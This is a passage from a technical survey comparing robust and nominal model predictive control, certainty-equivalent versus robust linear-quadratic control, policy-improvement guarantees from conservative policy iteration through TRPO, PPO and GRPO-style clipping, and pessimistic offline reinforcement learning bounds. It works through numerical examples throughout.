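Mayne objected first to the computation. A modest process control problem has about 150 states, 50 control variables and 50 limits on outputs. Even nominal MPC needs a horizon of ten steps or fewer to keep a problem of that size manageable. He estimated that a method that plans against several thousand randomly sampled disturbance sequences would have about 100,000 constraints. Tubes avoid this growth in constraints when the system is linear, but in a nonlinear system the tube's width changes along the path and is hard to compute beforehand. Since 2015, faster computers have weakened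 this objection more than his other two.

Hard limits on the state can make the planning problem infeasible. If something outside the model pushes the plant to a state from which no plan satisfies every limit, the optimiser returns no action, and the plant needs a separate recovery procedure. The process industries therefore use soft constraints on the state, which allow violations but penalise them heavily, so the optimiser can always return an action. Limits on the controls stay hard, because a valve can't open beyond its physical range. Soft constraints don't guarantee that the state stays within its limits, but they keep the controller working after an event that its designer did not foresee.

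The other objection concerns the plant's operators, who have to look after the controller without being control experts. They find it helpful to see the controller's forecast of the temperature or pressure, with the limits marked. Mayne argues that robust methods often can't give them a useful forecast. Predictions based on a fixed sequence of actions, or a crude rule for reacting, cover a much wider range of outcomes than actually occurs, because the real controller keeps correcting itself. Engineers who can maintain more complicated controllers are also scarce.

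Mayne proposed keeping conventional MPC in the plant and tightening its limits, perhaps to half their original size in the initial plan. Extensive calculations before installation would determine how much tightening is enough. For nonlinear systems, he suggested checking the amount of tightening on sampled disturbances, which gives a stated probability of staying within the limits instead of a proof for every case.

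### How much robustness replanning provides

Plain MPC also has a worst-case guarantee. McAllister and Rawlings consider any region of starting states in which the planned cost stays below a chosen level. They show that for some δ > 0, if no disturbance exceeds δ, the nominal controller always finds a plan and brings the state close to the target, with the closeness depending on the largest disturbance. But the theorem gives no value for δ, so an engineer can't tell from it whether a particular plant's disturbances are small enough.

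Raković takes a less favourable view and calls conventional MPC fragile. He points out that a small disturbance can destroy stability in some systems, mostly because of limits on the state. His advice is to "ensure robustness by design rather than hoping to get it for free". The two positions are compatible because the theorem assumes a continuous model, a suitable condition on where each plan ends, and no hard limits on the state along the way. Raković's warning applies mainly to controllers with such limits, and industry's use of soft constraints removes many of those cases.

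Adding a model of the disturbances can even cost the controller a property that the nominal design has. In an example from McAllister and Rawlings, one tank drains by gravity into another, and the drainage rate is uncertain. It is 30% above normal with probability 35%, 30% below normal with probability 35%, and normal otherwise. The cost penalises squared deviations in the second tank 200 times as heavily as those in the first. With x₁ as the first tank's deviation from a normal height of 1, the flow between the tanks is

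(1 + w)(1 + x₁) = 1 + x₁ + w(1 + x₁)

The uncertain part of the flow, w(1 + x₁), shrinks as the first tank empties, so the stochastic controller lowers that tank's level to protect the second tank. Even in a simulation that starts on target and has no disturbance, the first tank's level settles about 60% below its target. A nominal controller would have left both tanks at their targets.

The stochastic controller departed from the target but met its objective, a lower expected cost over the assumed disturbances. If the cost represents money and engineers know the probabilities well, the departure may be worthwhile. For controllers meant to hold a target, Rawlings and McAllister endorse W. M. Wonham's 1969 warning that allowing for disturbances in the design of a feedback controller brings only marginal gains unless the disturbances are very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway".

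Another of their examples favours planning for disturbances. One state must stay between −1 and 1, and disturbances of up to 0.05 act on it. The nominal controller plans to reach the limit in the first step, so there is a 35% chance that a disturbance pushes the state past it. The stochastic controller and an idealised tube controller both leave a buffer and never break the limit. These two perform almost identically, even though the tube controller needs only the size of the disturbances and not their probabilities. From the second step on, all three controllers perform about equally well. The protection matters when a plant runs close to a limit it must not cross.

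### When the model itself is wrong

Rawlings and McAllister leave open how well nominal or stochastic MPC tolerates errors in the model, as opposed to disturbances. Theorists have answered this question for linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints. The best controller there is a fixed gain, u = Kx, so they can compare the cost J of a controller designed from an estimated model with the lowest possible cost J*.

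Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared the nominal design with a robust one by Sarah Dean and colleagues. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated matrices A and B. The guarantees are

robust: J − J* ≤ 10(1 + ‖K*‖)Ψ J* ε + terms of order ε²

nominal: J − J* ≤ C ε²

K* is the optimal gain, Ψ is the H∞ norm of the optimal closed loop, and C depends on the system. Halving the error halves the main term of the robust bound but cuts the nominal bound to a quarter. The nominal loss is quadratic because a small model error shifts the gain by a proportional amount, and the cost, which is flat at its minimum, rises with the square of that shift. Since the error in an estimate typically shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, the nominal bound falls as 1/n and the robust one only as 1/√n.

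Both results require the error ε to be small. The robust guarantee holds if ε is at most 1/(5(1 + ‖K*‖)Ψ). At that limit the main term of the bound equals 2J*, so the bound allows a cost three times the optimum. The nominal guarantee holds only while its bound is below the variance of the noise, and Mania and colleagues stress that this requires a much smaller ε. These thresholds differ from system to system, so they don't contradict Doyle's finding that no fixed margin covers all LQG controllers.

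*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-state example of what happens beyond the thresholds. The system is x⁺ = *a*x + u + w with *a* = 1.05, so a deviation grows by 5% per step without correction. The cost weights squared control effort 1,000 times as heavily as squared deviation. If the estimate of *a* is 1.01, the nominal design corrects only 4.2% of the deviation at each step, so the deviation still doubles about every 90 steps and the cost is infinite. Fujinami and colleagues note that a gain designed for the largest plausible value of *a* stabilises the system over a wide range. The table compares the nominal design with one that adds 0.05 to the estimate as a precaution.

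| Estimate of a (true value 1.05) | Nominal design: cost above optimum | Cautious design: cost above optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0% | 29% |
| 1.04 | 4% | 21% |
| 1.03 | 26% | 14% |
| 1.02 | 193% | 7% |
| 1.01 | unstable | 2% |

The nominal design is better when the estimate is good, but its cost rises steeply as the error grows, and the loop becomes unstable when the estimate is about 0.034 too low. Overestimates are less dangerous, and an estimate of 1.09 raises the nominal cost by 21%. The theorems cover much smaller errors. For this system, the robust guarantee holds up to an error of about 0.010, and the nominal guarantee can't hold above about 0.0009. Between 0.0009 and 0.034 the nominal design works, but its theorem doesn't prove it. The designer also can't check the theorems' conditions directly, because they depend on the true system.

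Mania and colleagues report that experiments by Dean and colleagues followed the same pattern, with the nominal design performing better once the errors were small enough. Dean's group also tried a robust procedure that guaranteed stability but not a level of performance. At small errors it performed better than their full robust design, because the stability requirement no longer affected the solution and the procedure produced the nominal controller.

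The contrast between linear and quadratic loss depends partly on which robust design is used and how it is analysed. Fujinami and colleagues studied a design that minimises the worst-case shortfall from the best controller, instead of the worst-case cost, and proved that its loss also falls as 1/n. Its bound is still larger than the nominal one, because it treats every unknown parameter as if it were as damaging as the worst one, whereas the nominal bound adds up the parameters' separate effects. They suspect that the robust design does lose more in practice, but have not proved it. The robust design often needs much less data before its guarantee applies, but it requires optimisation over matrix inequalities, which is hard to extend to large or nonlinear systems.

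Robotics engineers more often use domain randomisation, which trains a controller to do well on average over many randomly drawn models. Fujinami and colleagues proved that, if the models come from a suitable region around the estimate, the controller's loss shrinks at the same rate as the nominal design's. In their simulations of a three-state system with 500 random seeds, both the robust and the randomised designs stabilised the system with less data than the nominal design needed, and with more data the randomised design overtook the robust one. They could not prove that randomisation beats the nominal design when data is scarce, so in such cases it remains a heuristic substitute for the robust design.

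## Guaranteed policy improvement and the clipping rule that replaced it

Training changes a policy many times, and any change can make it worse. In 2002 two researchers found a way to update a policy so that its average return provably does not fall. The guaranteed minimum is the previous policy's return, so it rises whenever an update improves the policy. Later researchers relaxed the method in two steps, and the second produced the clipping rule, which lacks this guarantee but is now used to train many language models.

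### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Policy improvement methods usually estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average choice in the same state. The new policy then takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state. This works if the estimates are exact. But if the estimated state values are off by up to ε, the return can fall by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, that is 198ε.

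Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping most of the old policy. Their method, conservative policy iteration, follows a candidate policy π′ with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise:

π_new = (1 − α) π_old + α π′

The candidate's advantages come from states that the old policy visits, and the mix of states hardly changes if the candidate seldom acts. For small α, the expected gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible harm from reaching different states grows only as α², so a small enough α guarantees an improvement. If R is the largest reward, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and R, and the candidate's average advantage A is positive, then setting α to (1 − γ)A/4R raises the return by at least A²/8R.

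With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the candidate chooses one action in 4,000. The guaranteed gain is about an eighth of 1% of the scale. The proof also assumes that the system can be restarted from states drawn from a chosen distribution. The guarantee applies to the average return from those states, which may differ from the states where the system starts in use.

Neural networks also create a storage problem, because a mixture of two networks is not a network of the same kind. After a thousand updates, the designer has to store a thousand networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration yet guarantees improvement at every step when the value functions are approximate.

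### A bound for any policy

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to policies that are not mixtures. Their method is known as TRPO, and its bound is

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max KL(π_old‖π_new)

C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

The new symbols have these meanings:

- η is a policy's average return.
- L is the return predicted for the new policy on the assumption that it visits the same states as the old one.
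- max KL is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the two policies' action probabilities.
- ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state under the old policy.

If the new policy is the same as the old one, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals the old return. The policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore has a return at least as high as the old policy's.

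The factor (1 − γ)² makes the penalty very large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 adds a penalty of 396. If no reward is above 1, the highest possible return is 100.

Suppose that in every state one action earns 1 and the other loses 1, and neither affects what happens next. A policy that chooses at random has a return of 0, on a scale from −100 to 100. Raising the better action's probability from 50% to 57% is a KL change of about 0.01 and lifts the return to 14. The bound guarantees a return of only 14 − 396 = −382, which is below the worst possible return. The update that maximises the bound raises the probability to just 50.13%, for a guaranteed gain of 0.13. The bound is this conservative because it must also hold in tasks where actions can lead to bad states, which cannot happen here.

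### From a penalty to a limit

Schulman and colleagues wrote that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm drops the penalty and maximises L while keeping the KL divergence within a fixed limit δ, which they set at 0.01. Limiting the divergence in every state would create too many constraints, so they limited its average over the states visited. They also used estimated advantages, although the theorem assumes exact ones.

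After these changes, the bound no longer guarantees that an update improves the policy. If the limit applied in every state and the advantages were exact, the bound would still cap the loss from one update at C × δ = 396, almost twice the range of returns in the example. An average limit gives weaker protection, because the policy can change by a KL of 1 in a state that accounts for 1% of visits if it stays the same everywhere else. That is enough to move an action's probability from 50% to 96%. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved limits on how much worse the policy can get in one update under an average limit. These results partly restore the theory, but they do not guarantee improvement.

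TRPO worked well in practice. It learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a related method that used a fixed penalty instead of a limit on policy change never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Schulman and colleagues could run the version that limits the change at every state only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO.

### From a limit to a clip

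TRPO still has to solve a constrained problem at every update, and it does not work with some common network designs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a rule that takes a few lines of code. Their method, PPO, compares the new and old probabilities of each action taken:

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

It then maximises the average of

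min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A )

Here A is the action's estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest value inside it. The width c is often 0.2. If an action had a probability of 50% and a positive advantage, the objective increases as the probability rises to 60%, then stays flat. If the advantage was negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 40%, then stays flat. When a probability moves in the wrong direction, taking the minimum keeps the full loss in the objective, so training can still correct the change.

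Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound on performance. It is a lower bound on the unclipped objective, but the unclipped objective does not account for how updating the policy changes the states visited, so it can overstate the true return. According to *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the usual form of PPO, which has no KL term, therefore loses the improvement guarantee.

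PPO also lacks TRPO's limit on how much one update can reduce performance, because clipping does not keep the new policy close to the old one. Once an action's probability ratio passes the clipping limit in the direction that raises the objective, its term contributes no gradient, but updates for other actions change the same network and can move the ratio further. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping "is not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee". Clipping is a heuristic substitute for TRPO's limit on policy change, which was already a loose version of the penalty in the proof.

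Clipping scored better than the alternatives closer to the theory. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82 at c = 0.2. The best adaptive KL penalty averaged 0.74 and the best fixed one 0.72. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because training on one task ended far below the random policy. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reported that clipping had become the most common choice among practitioners.

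### How much the clip contributed

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the standard PPO program had nine changes from TRPO besides the clip, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and reducing the learning rate during training. They trained at least 80 agents for each average in the table.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
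|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard program | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without the clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extra changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Engstrom and colleagues found that the extra changes mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. TRPO with these changes clearly beat PPO on the humanoid task. PPO without the clip roughly matched standard PPO on two of the three tasks, but the comparison somewhat favours the unclipped version because they searched for its best combination of extra changes and used a fixed combination for standard PPO.

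They also measured how much the policies changed. At the start of each round of updates every ratio equals 1, so the first step is the same with or without the clip, and its size depends on the optimiser. The largest ratios regularly exceeded the clip's limit, but the average KL divergence stayed small in well-tuned runs. Much of the restraint that the clip was supposed to provide therefore came from the learning rate and other settings.

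These experiments used small networks and simulated robots, where a bad update wastes only computer time and the researcher can go back to a saved copy. Language-model developers can also restore saved copies during training, so a guarantee for every update is less valuable to them than to someone training a physical robot that can break.

### The clip in language models

In language-model training, an action is usually a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that keeps its ratio and clip. PPO estimates advantages with a second network that predicts returns, whereas GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites savings in memory and computation as a reason to prefer GRPO for large models.

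Most published evidence about current practice comes from companies that release their models' weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a GRPO objective with the original symmetric clip, and DeepSeek also used GRPO to train the specialist models it merged into its V4 series. Several other developers have changed the clip.

ByteDance's DAPO system widens only the upper side of the clipping range, a change called Clip-Higher. With c = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the incentive stops, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. The probability of unlikely tokens therefore grows slowly. *APPO* (2026) lists Clip-Higher among DAPO's remedies for entropy collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety, and for unstable training.

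Another change, CISPO from the MiniMax-M1 project, keeps the updates from tokens that PPO's rule would ignore but limits their weight. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses a similar rule, which scored higher than GRPO with Clip-Higher on a mathematics test and a programming test. The paper's explanation is that the ordinary clip discards updates at uncertain points in an answer, where the choice of token matters most.

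GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies the clip to whole answers, using the geometric average of the token ratios. Its limits are 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. These widths are not comparable with GRPO's 0.2, because an average ratio of 1.0004 over 1,000 tokens makes the whole answer 49% more likely. GSPO still excludes many tokens from updates. *DCPO* (2025) measured the share at more than 11% on one model and more than 15% on another.

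Large training systems also create differences that PPO's designers did not have to consider. The software that generates answers may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, and some answers come from a version that is several updates old. *GLM-5* (2026) applies a two-sided clip directly to the probabilities recorded during generation, so it does not need to track old versions. DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a filter that drops a below-average answer if the current model has become much less likely to produce it. DeepSeek's engineers also force the training software to send each token through the same parts of the network as during generation. They found this crucial for stability, which, as in the robot experiments, depends heavily on details outside the clip.

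All these rules compare the model with a recent version of itself, so small changes can add up. Even if every round stays within a clip of 0.2, a token's probability can climb from 1% to 95% in 25 rounds. A separate KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy is used to limit the total change.

Some researchers have returned to the theory to set clipping limits. TRPO's bound doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, because GRPO doesn't discount later tokens (γ = 1), which makes the penalty coefficient infinite. *EPIC* (2026) starts from a version of the bound for answers of finite length and derives its clipping limits from TRPO's framework. It outperformed other clipping methods in reasoning tests. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a separate clipping width for each prompt from a limit on the KL divergence, though the derivation is exact only when a batch contains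 a single prompt.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses the change in the states that the policy visits, which Kakade and Langford controlled with a small α. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens up to that point. A thousand ratios of 1.01 give a factor of about 21,000, and in the experiments this correction made training highly unstable. Removing the most extreme values did not prevent a collapse. Replacing the product with the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1.01 in this example, made training stable, but the correction was no longer exact.

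## Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning: what is proved

TRPO and PPO collect new data after every update, so if the policy overrates an action, the next round of trials reveals the mistake. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed dataset, so an overrated action stays overrated until the policy is deployed. Since 2020 theorists have proved that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty limits the harm from these errors. Their theorems require only weak assumptions about which actions the dataset covers, but they need either enormous amounts of data or strong assumptions about the functions that estimate values.

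### Why untried actions look good

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem where the best option always gives a reward of 0.5, while each poor option gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain 990 trials of the best option and one trial of each of ten poor options. There is a 94% chance that at least one poor option gave 1 on its only trial. If so, a learner that picks the option with the highest average reward will choose a poor one and get 0.25 per trial on average instead of 0.5. More trials of the best option would not help, because its estimate is already exact.

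In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this effect spurious correlation, because the learner's choice depends on the same data as the errors in its estimates. Choosing the option with the highest lower bound avoids the mistake here, because at 95% joint confidence the best option's lower bound is 0.44 and every poor option's is below zero.

Errors also accumulate over many steps. Most methods estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state, which researchers call bootstrapping. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours overestimates at every step, and these add to the estimates for earlier steps. Suppose each step of a 50-step task offers ten actions that all give a reward of 0.5, and the estimated rewards have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.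 The highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.654, so the estimated return for the whole task is about 32.7, although the true return is 25 under every policy.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, plans backwards from the end of the task. The record contains K episodes of H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
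2. Starting at the last step, use regression on the record to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, for each state and action.
3. Subtract a penalty, Γ, that depends on how uncertain the estimate is.
4. Raise negative results to zero, and lower any result that exceeds what the remaining steps could earn.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised value, and use that as the value of the state.
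6. Move back one step and repeat from the regression.

The theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the regression error for every state, action and step, with a probability of at least 1 − ξ. When the penalty is large enough, the chosen policy falls short of the optimal policy π* by at most

2 · Σ E[ Γ(s, a) ]

The sum runs over the H steps, and E is the average over the states and actions that π* would produce.

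The penalised values never exceed the true ones, so the value computed for the starting state is a guaranteed minimum for the chosen policy's return. At each step, the penalised value of the optimal action may be too low by up to 2Γ, because the estimate itself may be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. Adding these amounts along the optimal policy's path bounds how far the chosen policy's return can fall below the optimal one. Penalties on other actions don't appear in this bound, so having little data on a bad action doesn't loosen it.

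### The penalty in numbers

Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for linear problems, in which d known features of a state and action determine the expected reward and the next-state probabilities through linear formulas. If φ is the list of features,

Γ = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

β = c · d · H · √ln(2dHK/ξ)

The matrix Λ adds up the features recorded at that step, plus a small constant term. The theorem does not specify the constant c. If every state–action pair has its own feature, the square root in Γ is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the pair appears in the record at that step.

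Suppose there are 100 features, a horizon of 50 steps, a million episodes spread evenly over the features, a failure probability ξ of 0.05, and c = 1. The logarithm is then 26.0, so β is 100 × 50 × √26.0, or about 25,500. Each feature has 10,000 observations at each step, so the square root in Γ is about 0.01. The penalty is therefore about 255, while the largest possible return is 50.

The bound on the shortfall is 2 × 50 × 255, or about 25,500, which is too large to be informative. The algorithm also cannot rank the actions, because the penalty pushes every value below zero and the next step raises them all to zero. Getting the bound below 50, where it becomes informative, would take about 390 billion episodes, and getting it below 5 would take about 44 trillion. With a million episodes, the bound would be informative only if c were below 0.002.

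Jin and colleagues can remove a factor of about √d from β by using a separate part of the data for each step. In the example, this divides β by 10, but each step then has only a fiftieth of the data, so the penalty falls only to about 180.

Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is a linear problem on which the shortfall is at least a constant times the sum of the square-root terms along the optimal path. In the example that sum is 0.5, so with both constants set to 1, the upper bound is about 51,000 times the lower bound. They call their method minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst case, up to factors of the dimension and horizon. In this example, those factors determine whether the guarantee is informative.

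A much smaller penalty might work well in practice, but the theorem would no longer apply. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning it requires testing the resulting policies in the real environment, which isn't allowed in the offline setting.

### Covering one good policy

The strength of these results lies in how little the record has to cover. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by

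C* = max over s, a of [ d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ]

Here d* is the share of time that the optimal policy spends on each state-action pair, and μ is that pair's share of the record. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the record, C* is at least 10. If the whole record comes from the optimal policy, C* is 1.

Older theorems used the largest such ratio over all policies. A task might have 50 two-way choices in a row, with no two paths ever rejoining. If half of the data comes from the optimal policy and half from random choices, C* is at most 2, but the ratio for the worst-covered policy exceeds 10¹⁵. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) calls coverage of a single optimal policy arguably the weakest assumption under which a learner can find the optimal value. *Provably Good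 Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that, with a small conservative change, the standard update can find roughly the best policy within the part of the environment that the data covers.

Nobody can calculate C* from the record, because the optimal policy is unknown. But the guaranteed minimum doesn't depend on C*, so it still holds when coverage is poor, though it will be low.

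For a single repeated choice with N recorded trials, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that choosing by lower bound has a shortfall of about √(C*/N), ignoring logarithms. No method has a better worst case when C* is 2 or more. But when the best option makes up more than half of the record (C* below 2), copying the most common choice does far better. For example, if 80% of trials are of the best option, copying has an expected shortfall below one in a billion after 100 trials, while √(C*/N) is 0.11. No single setting of the penalty achieves the best rate in both situations, and the designer usually doesn't know which one applies.

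The lower-bound rule does better when there are several situations to choose in. If each choice affects only the immediate reward, the rule matches the best possible rate for every value of C*, up to logarithmic factors. For tasks with many steps, the amount of data that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove is enough for their method exceeds the amount they prove any method needs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two amounts differ by a factor of 10,000.

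### Value functions in general

There is a formula for the penalty in linear problems but not for neural networks. Penalties also complicate the regression because, as Che explains, a class of functions that can represent the ordinary estimate may be unable to represent the estimate minus a penalty.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid penalties at individual states. For each policy π, they keep the set F(π) of all value functions in a chosen class F that fit the record, and judge the policy by the lowest value that any of them gives the starting state s₀:

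max over π of [ min over f in F(π) of f(s₀, π) ]

This is the max-min problem of robust planning, with an uncertainty set of value functions in place of models. A function fits if the value it gives each recorded action is close to a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value the function gives the next state. Xie and colleagues measure the average squared gap between value and target, then subtract the smallest average squared gap that any function in F could have from the same targets. This removes the part due to chance.

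A single function has to fit all the data, so it usually can't take its lowest plausible value in every state at once. Pessimistic value iteration instead assumes the worst at each state separately, much as a rectangular uncertainty set does. In linear problems with few actions, the method of Xie and colleagues needs about 1/d as much data as pessimistic value iteration. In the example above, that would be a hundredth, which is still billions of episodes.

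The theorem makes two assumptions about F, realisability and completeness. Realisability means that, for every policy under consideration, F contains a good approximation of its true value function. That approximation then stays in the set, so the guaranteed minimum is valid. Completeness means that if F contains a function f, it also contains the result of updating f by one step. The update sets the value of each action to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state under f. Completeness keeps badly fitting functions out of the set, which prevents the minimum from being needlessly low.

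A larger function class makes realisability easier to satisfy but can break completeness. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, the task then ends, and every reward is zero. A class that contains only the zero function is complete. Now add a function that gives state 2 a value of 5 and state 1 a value of 0. Updating it gives state 1 a value just below 5 and state 2 a value of 0, and the class doesn't contain that function. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that a richer class can violate completeness more severely. Choosing a bigger network is therefore not enough to ensure that the guarantee holds.

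The max-min problem is also hard to solve. Xie and colleagues write that searching for the policy with the best pessimistic score "is not computationally tractable". Their practical version alternates between finding a value function that fits the recorded data but gives low values, and shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest values under that function. This version is faster, but its guarantee requires more data, because the error bound falls as n^(−1/5) instead of n^(−1/2), where n is the number of recorded transitions. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much data, against 100 times for the original.

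The practical version still assumes a routine that finds the minimising value function. Linear functions allow an exact solution under some conditions, but ordinary neural-network training guarantees only an approximate one, so the guaranteed minimum may not hold. Xie and colleagues left benchmark tests to future work. Theorists still use the method, and *OPRIDE* (2026) bases a theoretical analysis of learning from preferences on it.

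### When coverage is not enough

Completeness is a demanding assumption, so theorists wanted to know whether they could drop it. In 2019 Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that realisability would not be enough without it, even if the data covered every policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

In their example, the learner makes one real decision. Leaving discounting aside, a safe action pays 3/8 per step from then on. A gamble leads to one of a great many intermediate states and from there to a final state that pays either 1 per step or nothing. The record also includes intermediate states that the gamble can never reach, and doesn't mark which ones they are. These lead either to the final state that pays nothing or to a third final state, whose reward the record omits. Two versions of the world are possible:

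| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate states that the gamble can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the paying state from a reachable one | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded transitions to the paying state | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Recorded transitions to the state that pays nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Recorded transitions to the third state | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The gamble is worth 1/4 per step in version 1 and 1/2 in version 2, so the right decision depends on the version. The overall frequencies are identical in both, so a learner can tell the versions apart only if the same intermediate states appear repeatedly. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states. For a system with 10³⁰ states, that is at least a constant times 10¹⁰ samples. The bound holds even though the record covers every policy well and the learner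 has only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right.

A pessimistic learner that can't rule out either version takes the safe action and receives the 3/8 it predicted. In version 2, that is 1/8 less per step than it could have received. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of near-optimal performance, but the guaranteed minimum still holds.

Che compares the misleading data to records of a cleaning robot that somebody has placed on a shelf it could never reach by itself. Removing such records doesn't fully solve the problem. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data drawn only from states that real policies reach, with a requirement that grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the horizon. Later work found that complete episodes help, because the learner can add up several steps of actual rewards before it relies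 on an estimate. Che's survey lists these combinations, some of them proved only for linear functions:

| What the functions can represent | What the record covers | Form of the data | Is a practical amount of data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's value | Every policy | Separate transitions | No |
| Every policy's value | Every policy | Complete episodes | Yes |
| Every one-step update (completeness) | Every policy | Any | Yes |
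| Every one-step update, with fixed linear rewards | One good policy | Any | Yes |
| One policy's value | One good policy | Complete episodes | No |
| Every policy's value | One good policy | Complete episodes | Open in 2025 |

"Practical" here means that the amount of data needed grows as some power of the quantities involved, which can still be far too much. The 2024 positive result for fixed linear rewards includes an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, so computation is no longer the obstacle in that case.

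In the linear example, the data are spread evenly over the features, and the assumption that rewards and transitions are linear in those features keeps the required number of episodes in the billions or trillions. If the policies' values were linear in the features but rewards and transitions were not, some problems would need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, according to a lower bound by Wang and colleagues that Che describes. That is about 10⁸⁵ samples for d = 100 features and H = 50 steps. Errors in the estimates for later steps can grow by a factor of √d with each step backwards, even when the data are spread evenly over the features.

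### The case against a special role for pessimism

Xiao and colleagues showed that lower-bound, average and upper-bound rules have nearly the same worst-case regret, which seems to contradict the claim that pessimism is optimal. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) conclude in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* that pessimism may play no special role in offline learning, since many rules are minimax optimal under the natural criterion.

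The disagreement is about how to score a rule. If the record contains hardly any trials of the best option, every rule can do badly, and these cases dominate an unweighted worst case. Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted criterion that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option in each problem. Pessimism scores best on that criterion. Jin and colleagues' lower bound is weighted similarly, because it divides the shortfall by the uncertainty along the optimal path.

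Weighting makes sense if the people who produced the record were reasonably good at the task, as experienced doctors or drivers would be, and is harder to defend otherwise. Theorists also cannot settle the matter by asking for a rule that is best on each problem separately, because Xiao and colleagues prove that none exists for a fixed record.

Gabbianelli and colleagues find that pessimism can still help a learner compete with a well-covered policy. In their setting, an adversary sets the rewards in each of n rounds, and the learner sees only the rewards of the actions that another policy picks. Suppose that policy picks the best of ten actions half of the time and another action once in 10,000 rounds. With a slight pessimistic adjustment tuned to this coverage, the bound on total regret against the best action is about 3√n. Without the adjustment, the standard analysis gives a bound on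 the order of 100√n, because it depends on the least-covered action.

### Whether the bounds predict practice

A bound that is far too large can still be useful if it ranks problems correctly by difficulty. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) tested this on deterministic benchmark problems small enough for exact calculation, including shortened Atari games. Earlier bounds on the amount of data needed correlated poorly with whether standard deep reinforcement learning succeeded. A better predictor was whether the actions that look best when followed by random play are also best when followed by optimal play. The agents could explore, so the results count against reinforcement learning bounds in general but do not directly test the pessimistic offline bounds.

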